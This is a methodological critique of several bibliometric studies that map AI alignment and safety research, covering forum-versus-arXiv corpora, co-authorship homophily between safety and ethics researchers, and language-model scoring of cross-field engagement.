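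Authorship is far more concentrated in alignment foundations than in any other area. Stuart Armstrong wrote about 16% of its articles, while the most prolific author in tool alignment wrote about 3%. The team measured concentration with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone writes the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one person writes nearly all of them. It was highest in alignment foundations.

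Some of this concentration comes from the format. Riedel and Deibel point out that a typical blog post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper, so a forum author can produce many more. Forum posts also tend to have one author or a small group, while a few of the arXiv papers have more than 60 authors. Until 2019, most forum users had no way to list a co-author, and the team suspected in 2022 that many still didn't know how. A co-authorship network built from these posts would therefore understate how much forum writers collaborated.

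### Two literatures in one corpus

The four leading authors in agent alignment are Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all Berkeley professors whose research includes robotics or reinforcement learning. The leading authors in the foundations cluster wrote mainly for the forum, one of them under the pseudonym "Diffractor". Of the six people with more than 60 articles across the whole corpus, five were regular forum writers and the other was Levine.

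Levine is in the corpus because other people judged his papers relevant, whether or not he saw himself as an alignment researcher. Concern about transformative AI probably didn't prompt all 55 of his papers in the cluster, and many may have come in through the newsletter. Russell, by contrast, has warned about the risks of advanced AI for years and founded a Berkeley centre that Riedel and Deibel list among their safety organizations. Even the top of this cluster therefore mixes a prominent member of the safety community with at least one researcher who probably wasn't a member, so it is weak evidence that academic machine learning was already at the centre of alignment research.

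Some evidence suggests continuity between the forum and arXiv literatures. Forum posts and arXiv papers tend to occupy different parts of Kirchner and colleagues' map, but they found no sharp boundary between the two. Armstrong is among the top five authors in four of the five clusters, including agent alignment. Paul Christiano is among the leading authors in two clusters, one found mostly on arXiv and the other mostly on the forum.

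However, none of this shows contact between the groups. Armstrong could write 22 articles about the alignment of agents without Levine ever working with him or reading them. The gap on the map is also partly due to style. The team acknowledges that formatting differences between the two sources bias the embedding, and a reader could often tell an abstract from the chatty opening of a blog post, whatever their subject.

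The corpus is best understood as two literatures that members of one community chose to combine. Finding out whether their authors formed a single community would require counting the co-authorships and citations between the two literatures. The dataset includes the authors' names, but the team did not publish such a count.

### What an AUC of 0.75 means

When the team plotted articles by year, arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. If the fall was real, safety researchers might have been abandoning academic formats. Riedel and Deibel had already seen a similar pattern in their bibliography, where technical papers from safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and technical work overall rose only if blog posts and other web content were counted. They considered the pandemic, missing papers and a move towards blogging as explanations, but couldn't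 decide among them.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had missed papers because most of their source lists dated from 2020 or earlier. To find them, they trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from the 1,679 papers that those papers cited. The classifier used logistic regression to score each paper based on its embedding. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the other 20%.

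The classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means it scores a random alignment paper from the test set higher than a random cited paper about three times out of four. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1.

An AUC of 0.75 is not the same as 75% accuracy. Because 70% of the papers were cited papers rather than alignment papers, a program that always answered "not alignment" would be right 70% of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5. The test set had about 480 papers, so chance alone could have moved the AUC by around 0.05 in either direction.

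The team calls this good performance, which may be fair for a tool that suggests reading. It is modest evidence of separation, though, because in a quarter of random pairs the classifier rated the cited paper as more like alignment research than the alignment paper. The comparison is also demanding, since papers that alignment researchers cite are probably closer to alignment than the average machine learning paper. A classifier could probably distinguish alignment papers more easily from a random sample of NeurIPS papers.

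The classifier uses only the text of titles and abstracts, so it doesn't measure social distance between researchers. It may put two papers by the same Berkeley student on opposite sides if one is about learning human preferences and the other is about robot grasping. It could also fail to distinguish two labs that never read each other's work if their abstracts were similar enough.

The team then ran the trained classifier on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added every paper that scored above 75%, a cut-off unrelated to the classifier's AUC of 0.75. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number, and the fall after 2019 disappeared.

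They were probably right that the fall came from outdated source lists, but the rise that replaced it is less trustworthy. They chose the filter's cut-off after skimming some articles and looking at how forum posts scored, and did not report how many of the added papers were about alignment. When relevant papers are rare, most of the papers such a filter accepts can be irrelevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 40,000 papers are about alignment, and the filter accepts half of those and one in ten of the others. It would add 4,320 papers, of which only 400, or 9%, would be relevant. The yearly count would then rise mainly because the whole arXiv section was growing. The data therefore don't support a retreat from arXiv to the forum, nor do they establish how fast alignment research on arXiv was growing.

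### Citations in one direction

The 1,679 cited papers show that alignment researchers used AI research from outside their own corpus. That rules out only the extreme case in which the community ignored all outside work. The team did not collect the papers that cite the 707 alignment papers, so their data don't show how much researchers outside the community read or cited alignment work.

Even the data on what alignment papers cite are incomplete. There are about 2.4 cited papers for each alignment paper, which seems low in a field where papers often list dozens of references. Some references are to books, journal articles or other alignment papers, and many papers cite the same sources, which would lower the figure, but the paper doesn't explain how the team extracted the references. It also doesn't report how often each source was cited, so readers can't calculate what share of the alignment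 papers' references were to work outside the field. The citation sample excludes forum posts, which make up three-quarters of the articles.

Riedel and Deibel had Google Scholar citation counts for nearly all the papers in their bibliography, but no data on who was citing them. They noticed that papers on the edge of their subject, such as those on self-driving cars or interpretability, had wider audiences and could dominate the list of most-cited work. This fits CSET's citation clusters, where topics that mainstream researchers already cared about also drew most of the attention.

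### The remark about insularity

The team posted a shorter version of the paper on the forum in 2022, titled *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. There they went further than in the paper and described foundations research as "insular and pushed by comparatively few researchers". They also called it poorly integrated into more applied alignment research.

The author counts support the claim of comparatively few researchers. The evidence for poor integration is much weaker. The team points to the distance on the map between the foundations cluster and the applied ones, but that distance reflects wording. A mathematician who writes about decision theory will use different words from an engineer who trains robots, even if they talk every day. In the same post, the team notes that the arXiv papers they added later seem to fill some of the gap between foundations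 and agent alignment.

A claim of insularity concerns whom people read, cite and work with, and the team measured none of these. They may still have been right, since they worked in the field and presented their view as agreeing with what others had already observed. But the remark is an informed opinion about a division inside alignment research and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement of the distance between alignment and machine learning.

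### What a database of papers leaves out

A database of journals and conferences would miss every forum post in the corpus, which make up 75% of its articles. Posts are usually shorter than papers, so the share of research lost would be smaller, but the loss would be very uneven across topics. Most of the foundations cluster would be missing, along with much of the work on value alignment and governance. The remaining work would look like a branch of academic machine learning, with Levine as its most prolific author. An analyst who used only the forum would find a field led by Armstrong and Garrabrant, with almost no robotics professors.

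Later studies have handled the omission in different ways. *AI Safety for Everyone* covers only peer-reviewed work, and its limitations section acknowledges that this leaves out preprints and two forums that are central to parts of the community. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts papers by three companies and lists research that companies publish in other formats as a potentially significant gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the 2022 analysis as evidence that safety researchers often use preprints and blog posts, but they describe adding only preprints to their corpus. *What holds AI safety together* uses 200 hand-picked papers instead of a database.

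Citations to forum posts are just as hard to track. According to *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a short post from 2023, neither site had an easy way to produce a reference to a post for use in an academic paper. A commenter replied that adding one would be simple, but getting posts into Google Scholar and the tools that depend on it would be hard. Gwern Branwen answered that he had managed this for his own site, gwern.net, with a few HTML tags, though he still checks the results by hand.

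The omission is only partial, since the title of *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* indicates that the search engine has picked up part of a neighbouring forum. Authors can also turn a post into a preprint, but arXiv's moderators have rejected some of these preprints. When an academic paper cites a post, the reference may not name the post's author. The reference list of *Mind the Gap!* gives the author of an essay on types of misalignment as "Alignment Forum", so a program that counted citations by author would credit the website.

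### After 2022

Kirchner and colleagues planned regular updates to their analysis, but none seems to have appeared. Volunteers later took over the dataset, now called StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, and added company research pages, more blogs and posts from the Effective Altruism Forum. Its description lists "selected posts" from LessWrong, with a warning that they give too much weight to doom and existential risk, and has no separate entry for the Alignment Forum. Anyone repeating the 2022 analysis with this version would therefore use a different sample, and could mistake a change in the selection for a change in the field. In August 2024, StampyAI's latest uploads were about nine months old.

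No count of academic citations to Alignment Forum posts has turned up either. The forum's software lists the later posts that link to each post, which helps measure influence inside the community but not beyond it. Counting academic citations is feasible, because the London School of Economics (LSE) has done it for its own blogs. LSE Impact Blog's *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere* (2017) used Scopus, a large database of academic literature, to find published research that cited LSE blog posts. An analyst could search reference lists for the Alignment Forum's address in the same way, though this would miss references that omit the address. The LSE project also interviewed academics who regularly cited the blogs, and several described themselves as only "sporadic readers".

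## Safety and ethics authors at machine learning conferences

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller built the co-authorship network in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* from conference papers, which are easier to count than forum posts because proceedings list every author. They released the paper in December 2025, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published a revised version in its conference proceedings in July 2026. They compare safety researchers with ethics researchers and conclude that a "schism" divides them, mainly because 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one of the two fields. Some divide probably exists, but the 83.1% is a poor measure of it, and two of their other main claims don't match their own tables.

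### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Four are the large AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, and five publish research on natural language processing. The other three are AIES and FAccT, the main ethics conferences, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML came out too late to include.

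They then kept only the papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, 114 for safety (such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking") and 102 for ethics (such as "gender bias" and "data privacy"). From these, they used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Venue | Papers collected | Passed the keywords | Kept by the model | Share kept |
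|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5.1% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 5.5% |
| Five language venues | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 | 92% |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 | 91% |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 | 112 | 86% |
| Total as published | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 6.3% |

The venue figures in the keyword column add up to 85 fewer than the published total, which is a small error. A more worrying problem is that the model kept 98% of the ICLR papers that passed the keyword filter but only 53% of the NeurIPS papers, although the two conferences publish similar work. The keyword filter therefore probably worked differently on the two.

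Roytburg and Miller's test of their keywords raises a similar doubt, because the version of the filter they tested may not be the one they used. They tried the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, with false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. If 41% of unrelated NeurIPS papers contain a safety keyword, far more than 13% of all NeurIPS papers should have passed the filter. If the false positives were instead mostly papers from the other field, many papers in the final corpus should contain keywords from both lists, but only 9.5% do.

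The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113. They agreed with each other on 111, which Roytburg and Miller report as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is just the share of matching decisions. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and would be about 0.85 if the checkers accepted roughly half the papers, which is still good agreement. But all 120 papers had already passed the keyword filter, so the check doesn't measure how many relevant papers the keywords missed.

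### Half the authors are "mixed"

The keywords also determine who counts as a safety or an ethics author. Each paper's score is the number of its safety keyword matches divided by the total number of its keyword matches. A paper is pure safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores anything in between. Roytburg and Miller combine the scores of an author's papers in the same way, so an author is pure only if all the keyword matches in their papers come from the same list.

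The keyword lists make this rule more arbitrary than it sounds. "Testing", "validation" and "explainability" are safety keywords, while "transparency", "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords. A fairness researcher whose abstract mentions validation counts as mixed, and a member of the safety community who writes only about regulating dangerous models can count as a pure ethics author. Roytburg and Miller also had Gemini sort each paper into one of the two fields by its main topic. They don't mention using those categories to label authors, although doing so would probably have been more accurate.

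Before building the author network, the researchers dropped the 16,126 of 20,690 authors who had only one paper in the corpus. This changed the mix of labels considerably.

| | Number | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,442 | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with one paper | 16,126 | 52.1% | 38.8% | 9.1% |
| Authors with two or more | 4,564 | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

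A small majority of the remaining authors have used the vocabulary of both fields, which fits poorly with the paper's description of a schism. If authors with two papers had drawn them at random from the corpus, about 41% would have used only one field's vocabulary, and the share would be lower still for authors with more papers. The actual share is 49%, so authors do tend to stay on one side, but the tendency looks modest. A stray keyword can make a specialist look mixed, so these figures may understate the tendency.

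### How the overall figure can exceed both groups

In the author network, 83.1% of ties join members of the same field, compared with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. This may look like a mistake, because an overall figure normally lies between the figures for its parts.

The arithmetic works if only three kinds of tie exist. Let $S$ be the number of safety–safety ties, $E$ the number of ethics–ethics ties and $X$ the number of ties between the fields. The group figures are then

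$$\frac{S}{S+X} = 0.735 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{E}{E+X} = 0.682,$$

which give $S = 2.77X$ and $E = 2.14X$. The overall figure follows:

$$\frac{S+E}{S+E+X} = \frac{4.92}{5.92} = 83.1\%.$$

A tie between the fields lowers both the safety figure and the ethics figure but counts only once in the overall figure. The formula also reproduces, to within rounding, the other nine sets of figures that Roytburg and Miller report. Counting the ends of the same ties instead, as in the in-group share for the invented network, gives 84.7% for safety and 81.1% for ethics, and the overall figure falls between them, as expected.

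The formula doesn't cover mixed authors, who are 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how the calculation treats them, either in the appendix or in the published version, which omits the appendix. Their own labelling rule means they can't have simply left mixed authors out.

A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper in the corpus. Every paper in the corpus contains at least one safety or ethics keyword. A safety keyword would stop the ethics author from being pure, and an ethics keyword would do the same to the safety author. Without the mixed authors, $X$ would therefore be zero and homophily would be 100%, regardless of who worked with whom.

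Since the published figure includes ties between the fields, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one field, perhaps according to whether their scores were above or below one half. The published version links to the code, so anyone could check this. Whatever rule they used, they can't be right that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

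### What the 83.1% is worth

Neither group in this network is tiny, unlike the minority in the invented network of 1,000 authors. Based on the ties above, safety authors hold about 55% of all tie ends and ethics authors about 45%. With random mixing, 50.6% of ties would fall within a group. The actual share of 83.1% corresponds to an assortativity of 0.66, which is high.

The author labels and co-authorship ties come from the same papers, which can create some of the separation by itself. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% is significantly higher than the figures for networks with shuffled labels or rewired ties. But shuffling gives members of the same team unrelated labels, and rewiring separates teammates, so both null models will almost always produce a lower number. A fairer test would label each author without using the papers they share with the co-author they are being compared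 to. Many of these authors have only two or three papers in the corpus, so this test would leave few papers to base their labels on.

A second network, which links papers that share an author, gives some idea of how much the labels matter. Overall homophily falls to 71.2%, meaning that about 29% of linked pairs are on opposite sides. Assortativity, calculated as before, falls from 0.66 to 0.40.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a small number of "bridge" authors who connect two separate literatures. A more ordinary possible explanation is the way authors are labelled. Someone with four safety papers and one ethics paper may count as a safety author in the author network, while in the paper network their ethics paper is tied to all four safety papers. The paper network therefore records changes of subject within a career that the author network averages away, and would do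 so even if hundreds of people published in both fields.

Homophily in the author network rises from 83.1% to 85.8% when the researchers remove the 100 best-connected authors, and to 90.7% when they remove the top 400. They take this as further evidence that a few people bridge the gap, but the same explanation may account for it. The best-connected authors usually have the most papers, so they are the most likely to have used both sets of keywords and to have labels that fit them badly. Removing them leaves people with two or three papers, whose labels are more likely to match those of their co-authors.

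Separate conferences could also explain part of the pattern. Of the 6,442 papers, 1,349 come from AIES and FAccT, while safety has no comparable conference. Some ethics authors may work together mainly because they belong to the FAccT community, which has its own disciplines and style of paper. Comparing homophily at NeurIPS alone with homophily in the full network would help separate the effect of venue from that of field, but Roytburg and Miller report only the combined figure. They also attribute the pattern to separate funding and academic departments, but have no data on either.

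### Are a few people holding the fields together?

In a co-authorship network, several chains of co-authors usually connect a safety author to an ethics author. Roytburg and Miller calculate how many of the shortest chains pass through the best-connected 1% and 5% of authors. They then remove the leading authors in batches and repeat the calculation.

| Authors removed | Top 1%, actual | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, ties rewired | Top 5%, actual | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, ties rewired |
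|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% of authors is about 46 people, and 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields go through them. When the labels are shuffled, so that the two groups are arbitrary, 52.9% of the paths still go through the top 1%. Only about five of the 58 percentage points are therefore related to safety and ethics. The rest comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors are on the shortest paths to almost everyone. For the top 5%, the difference between the real and shuffled labels is less than two points.

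Both differences are statistically significant, so the leading authors may be slightly more important between the fields than elsewhere. That is a much weaker finding than the "hub-and-spoke" structure that Roytburg and Miller describe in communication between safety and ethics.

They also call the connection between the fields "exceedingly fragile" because, they say, the figures fall faster than in the null models when they remove leading authors. Their table contradicts this. With 200 authors removed, the share of paths through the top 5% falls least in the actual network, by 42%, compared with 45% with shuffled labels and 76% in the rewired network.

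The 0.0% in the table is an artefact. The calculation keeps the original list of the top 1%, and no path can go through those 46 people once they have all been removed from the network. Both null models also show 0.0%. Some of the 46 evidently remained after the first 50 people were removed, so the ranking used for removal must differ slightly from the one that defines the top 1%.

More importantly, none of these figures measures whether safety and ethics authors are still connected. When a leading author is removed, the shortest path between two others may go through someone else. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless write that "overall connectivity plummets", and others have accepted this claim. The newsletter writer bradleclerc reports in *Closing the Gap* that without the top 1% of bridge authors the connectivity between the two communities "drops to zero". Testing fragility would require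 removing the leading authors and counting how many safety–ethics pairs are still connected.

The abstract also mistakenly attributes more than 85% of all bridging connections to "just 5% of papers". The only matching figure is 88.1% for the top 5% of authors, and Roytburg and Miller report no such calculation for papers. The published abstract still has the error but no longer includes the first version's sentence about removing a small number of authors or papers.

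### Distance between the fields

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of authors are connected within a given number of steps, where each step goes from one author to a co-author. These figures may be the paper's best evidence of separation.

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
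| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Safety–ethics pairs are the least connected within three steps, as expected if people mostly work within their own field. But by five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Ethics authors seem to form smaller or more scattered groups, while more safety authors belong to one large network. At seven steps, the difference between safety–ethics pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

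Roytburg and Miller don't mention in the main text that ethics authors are so poorly connected to each other. They compare the 16.9% with the 21.5% they obtained by shuffling labels, and present the difference as confirming the schism. Readers of the published version can't see the rest of the table because it was in the appendix.

The 21.5% is also hard to explain. Shuffling labels among a fixed set of safety and ethics authors should give, on average, the share of all pairs in that set who can reach each other. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, that share is 18.6%, based on the table. Safety authors would have to outnumber ethics authors by about five to one to produce 21.5%.

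The shuffle may also have given safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more co-authors. Including them would raise the chance figure. Much of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% would then exist because specialists have fewer connections in general, and the shortfall due to separation would be closer to 1.7 points than to 4.6. This is a guess, since sampling error or an undescribed step in the calculation could also be responsible. The figures for three steps don't depend on this guess, and they support a real but local separation, in which researchers' immediate circles are mostly in their own field and the difference fades a few steps further out.

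### Mainstream machine learning is missing

These results provide little evidence about the distance between AI safety and machine learning, because the filters removed about 94% of the papers. The 95,887 discarded papers include nearly all the mainstream work at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

A professor who had published 40 papers on computer vision and two on adversarial examples would appear in this network as a safety author with two papers. Co-authors from the other 40 papers would be left out unless they had safety or ethics papers of their own, and even those included would not be linked by their joint work on computer vision. The network therefore omits most of the connections that would show safety authors to be part of mainstream machine learning.

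Many of the pure safety authors may be people like this professor. The keywords include "out-of-distribution", "interpretability" and "human feedback", which researchers use whether or not they worry about advanced AI. CSET's citation clusters had already shown that thousands of mainstream researchers work on such topics. The 83.1% could therefore reflect a gap between technical machine learning and ethics just as easily as one between the safety community and ethics.

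Like any count of conference papers, the study misses safety researchers who never submit to conferences. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not been peer reviewed, might also appear as conference papers, and could not practically all be found without using the network itself. These reasons are reasonable for a study of conferences. But the author network includes only people with at least two papers at the twelve venues, so it also omits a researcher who posts regularly on the Alignment Forum and whose only paper at those venues was at NeurIPS.

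The study also can't show whether the fields are moving closer together. The number of relevant papers grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but all the network measures combine data from the whole period, so they can't distinguish a split that began to close in 2023 from one that was still widening.

However, Roytburg and Miller have much of the data for a better test, because they collected the author lists for all 102,329 papers before filtering them. Putting the discarded papers back as a third group would show how often safety authors at these conferences work with mainstream colleagues. This would still omit preprints and forum posts, so it would answer the question only for the part of the safety community that publishes in peer-reviewed venues.

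### Reading the papers instead of counting ties

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cover some of the missing researchers by including preprints from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in their safety corpus. They study separation through how each paper relates to the other field, rather than who wrote with whom. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, read 3,555 papers and judge this relationship.

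The model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it only cites it in passing, 3 if the discussion is a major thread, and 4 if the discussion is the central topic. Using the other field's methods doesn't count, so an ethics paper about RLHF scores 1 if it ignores safety researchers' arguments.

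The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field or treats the other only as an opponent, and 2 if it only uses elements of both. It scores 3 if it argues that the two sets of concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint framework, method or policy proposal. High and low scores on the two scales combine into four modes. The number of papers from each corpus can be calculated from the percentages Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh publish.

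| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 1,704 | 1,688 | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for the 95.4% mentioned earlier, and only 163 papers fall into the other three modes. The two fields engage with each other at similar rates, with 4.0% of the ethics papers and 5.2% of the safety papers in one of those three modes, but they engage in different ways. Twenty-six of the 32 confrontational papers come from the ethics corpus, while safety papers are more common in the two modes that combine the fields' concerns. A co-authorship network could not have shown this difference, because its ties don't indicate which field is addressing the other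 or what view it takes.

The labels have a weakness here too, because every paper from AIES or FAccT counts as ethics, whoever wrote it. If a member of the safety community publishes a paper at AIES attacking or defending safety research, the table counts it as an ethics paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal of, or withdrawal from, substantive engagement, but a low score doesn't show motive. The 95.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how often papers engage with other neighbouring fields. For example, 95% of ethics papers may also not engage with the literature on computer security.

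### How reliable is the model's judgement?

The authors checked the model's scores on 272 papers. Their first judgements agreed with the model's at a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. After they saw the model's reasons, agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since a model that reads the full text can point to a passage that a person missed. But a fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a doubtful score, so the later figures are not an independent test of the model's scores.

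Errors of this size affect the rare modes more than the overall disengagement rate. If the model mislabeled 2% of the disengaged papers, correcting those 68 labels would lower disengagement only from 95.4% to 93.5%, but it would increase the other three modes combined by more than 40%, from 163 papers to 231. The finding that most papers ignore the other field is therefore fairly safe, but comparisons within the 163, such as the 26 confrontational ethics papers against six from safety, need more caution.

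### Shared subjects without shared arguments

A paper can ignore the other field and still study the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, one of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk, along with the remedies it proposes. The categories came from separate lists for safety and ethics. Of the categories assigned to disengaged ethics papers, 17% came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list. For example, researchers in both fields study whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to and worry about opaque models. No second person checked these assignments, so the percentages are approximate.

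Papers that engage with the other field share more of its subjects, even when they are hostile to it. Confrontational ethics papers drew 30% of their categories from the safety list, close to the 33% and 39% in the two modes that integrate the fields. The corresponding share for confrontational safety papers was 57%, based on only six papers, compared with 56% and 61% in the integrating modes. Measured by shared vocabulary, these critics would appear close to the field they criticize. Their papers would count as links between the fields in a citation network, but probably not in a co-authorship network.

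A language model also recorded which risks and remedies each of the 163 papers discussed and what position the paper took on each. Of the 1,254 positions recorded, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with qualifications, and 1.4% contested it. By this count, the papers that cross the divide mostly accept that the problems are real, though again nobody compared the results with an independent human reading. The sample is also biased, because researchers who think the other field is worthless may never write about it.

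The wording of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Kirchner and colleagues used to map alignment research. For each year, they compared every safety paper with every ethics paper and averaged the similarities. The average rose mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, with no matching movement of ethics papers towards safety.

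This result might mean that safety researchers have taken up ethical questions, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may also be making scientific prose more uniform. Another possible explanation is the makeup of the corpus, since many of its safety papers come from the websites of companies and institutes. As these organizations began to publish on language models used by the public, their abstracts would have started to resemble ethics abstracts about the same models. The current version of the paper puts the result in an appendix, among figures that its authors consider too general to support detailed conclusions.

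With new definitions of the two fields, the same scoring instructions could compare AI safety with mainstream machine learning. The rule that borrowing a method doesn't count as engagement would then matter most, because nearly every technical safety paper uses methods from machine learning. The scores for mainstream papers would be more informative, since they would show how often those papers discuss the safety community's arguments at all.

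## Who wrote 200 well-known safety papers together

Anna Thieser and Jack LaViolette, doctoral students in social science at Columbia University, studied how university researchers fit into the AI safety community. They posted their study, *What holds AI safety together*, on LessWrong in 2026. They built co-authorship networks from 200 safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. In their view, universities are at the centre of these networks, and a small group of researchers with several affiliations holds the networks together.

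The results are preliminary. Thieser and LaViolette published their list of papers and asked readers to point out anything missing or mislabelled. They planned to collect answers for a month and then post revised networks, but no follow-up had turned up by October 2026. The closest thing to one is the abstract of *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, which they submitted with the Columbia sociologist Gil Eyal to a sociology conference held that August. The abstract describes the network as one of three studies and gives no new figures.

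### Weighting ties by team size

A paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 pairs of co-authors, many of whom may hardly know each other. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, handled this problem by assuming that authors divide their time equally among their co-authors. On a paper with $n$ authors, each tie then has a weight of $1/(n-1)$, and a pair who write several papers together add up the weights. In his example, two people share three papers, which have four, two and three authors. Their tie has a weight of

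$$\frac{1}{3} + 1 + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{11}{6}.$$

With this formula, the weights of an author's ties add up to the number of papers they co-wrote, regardless of team size.

Thieser and LaViolette write that they use Newman's weighting, but the formula they give, $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, reduces the influence of large teams much less than Newman's does.

| Authors on the paper | Pairs | Each tie, $1/(n-1)$ | Each tie, $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ | Whole paper, $1/(n-1)$ | Whole paper, $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ |
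|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 25 | 175 |

Newman's formula gives a 50-author paper the same weight as 25 two-author papers, which seems fair because both involve 50 author slots. The square-root formula gives it the same weight as 175 two-author papers. The square root may be a mistake in the write-up, with the correct formula in the code.

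The choice of weights doesn't affect who is connected to whom, only how strong the ties are. It could affect the betweenness scores, which count how many of the shortest paths between other authors run through a given person. Newman uses the inverse of a tie's weight as its length, so a tie from a 50-author paper is 49 times as long as one from a two-author paper. With the square root it would be only seven times as long, and many more shortest paths would run through big teams. Thieser and LaViolette don't specify whether their betweenness scores use the weights.

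They weight ties between institutions differently. If a paper has $a$ authors from one institution and $b$ from another, it adds a tie of

$$\ln(1 + a \times b).$$

Ten authors split evenly between two institutions produce a tie of $\ln 26$, or about 3.3, while a nine-to-one split produces $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The difference is meant to reflect the greater contact between institutions when each has five people on a paper than when one person joins another institution's team. The logarithm limits the influence of large teams, so 50 authors split evenly produce a tie only about twice as strong as ten do.

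But the formula doesn't correct for the number of institutions on a paper. If ten authors come from ten different universities, the paper creates 45 ties, each with a weight of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. Each university gains a total weight of 6.2 from a single author, nearly twice what each institution gains from the paper with five authors on each side. Papers with one author from each of many universities can therefore raise those universities' standing in the network considerably.

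### Why 95% of the authors are connected

More than 95% of the authors belong to the giant component, the largest part of the network in which everyone is linked directly or through others, as do 347 of the 363 institutions (95.6%). Thieser and LaViolette take the figure for authors as a sign of "a generally densely connected community".

The share is higher than in any of the fields Newman studied using papers from the late 1990s. He found 93% in biomedicine, 71% to 89% in branches of physics, and 57% in computer science, though he suspected that his computer science database was too incomplete to trust. In *Two Decades of Network Science as seen through the co-authorship network* (2019), which covers everyone who co-wrote a paper citing one of three founding works of network science, the largest component contains 32,904 of 52,406 authors, or 63%. Safety researchers are probably not so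 much better connected than all these groups, and two features of the corpus could explain the difference.

The first is the length of the author lists. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors, which would average nine per paper if nobody had written more than one. Some people wrote several, so the true average is higher. That puts these papers above the 8.96 that Newman reports for high-energy physics, a field known for its huge teams, and far above his 2.2 for computer science. When author lists are long, very few repeat authors can connect everyone. Suppose 20 papers have 50 authors each, and one person on each paper also worked on the next. All 981 authors would belong to one giant component, but it would not be dense. Of those authors, 962 would have only one paper, and losing any of the 19 linking authors would split the network in two.

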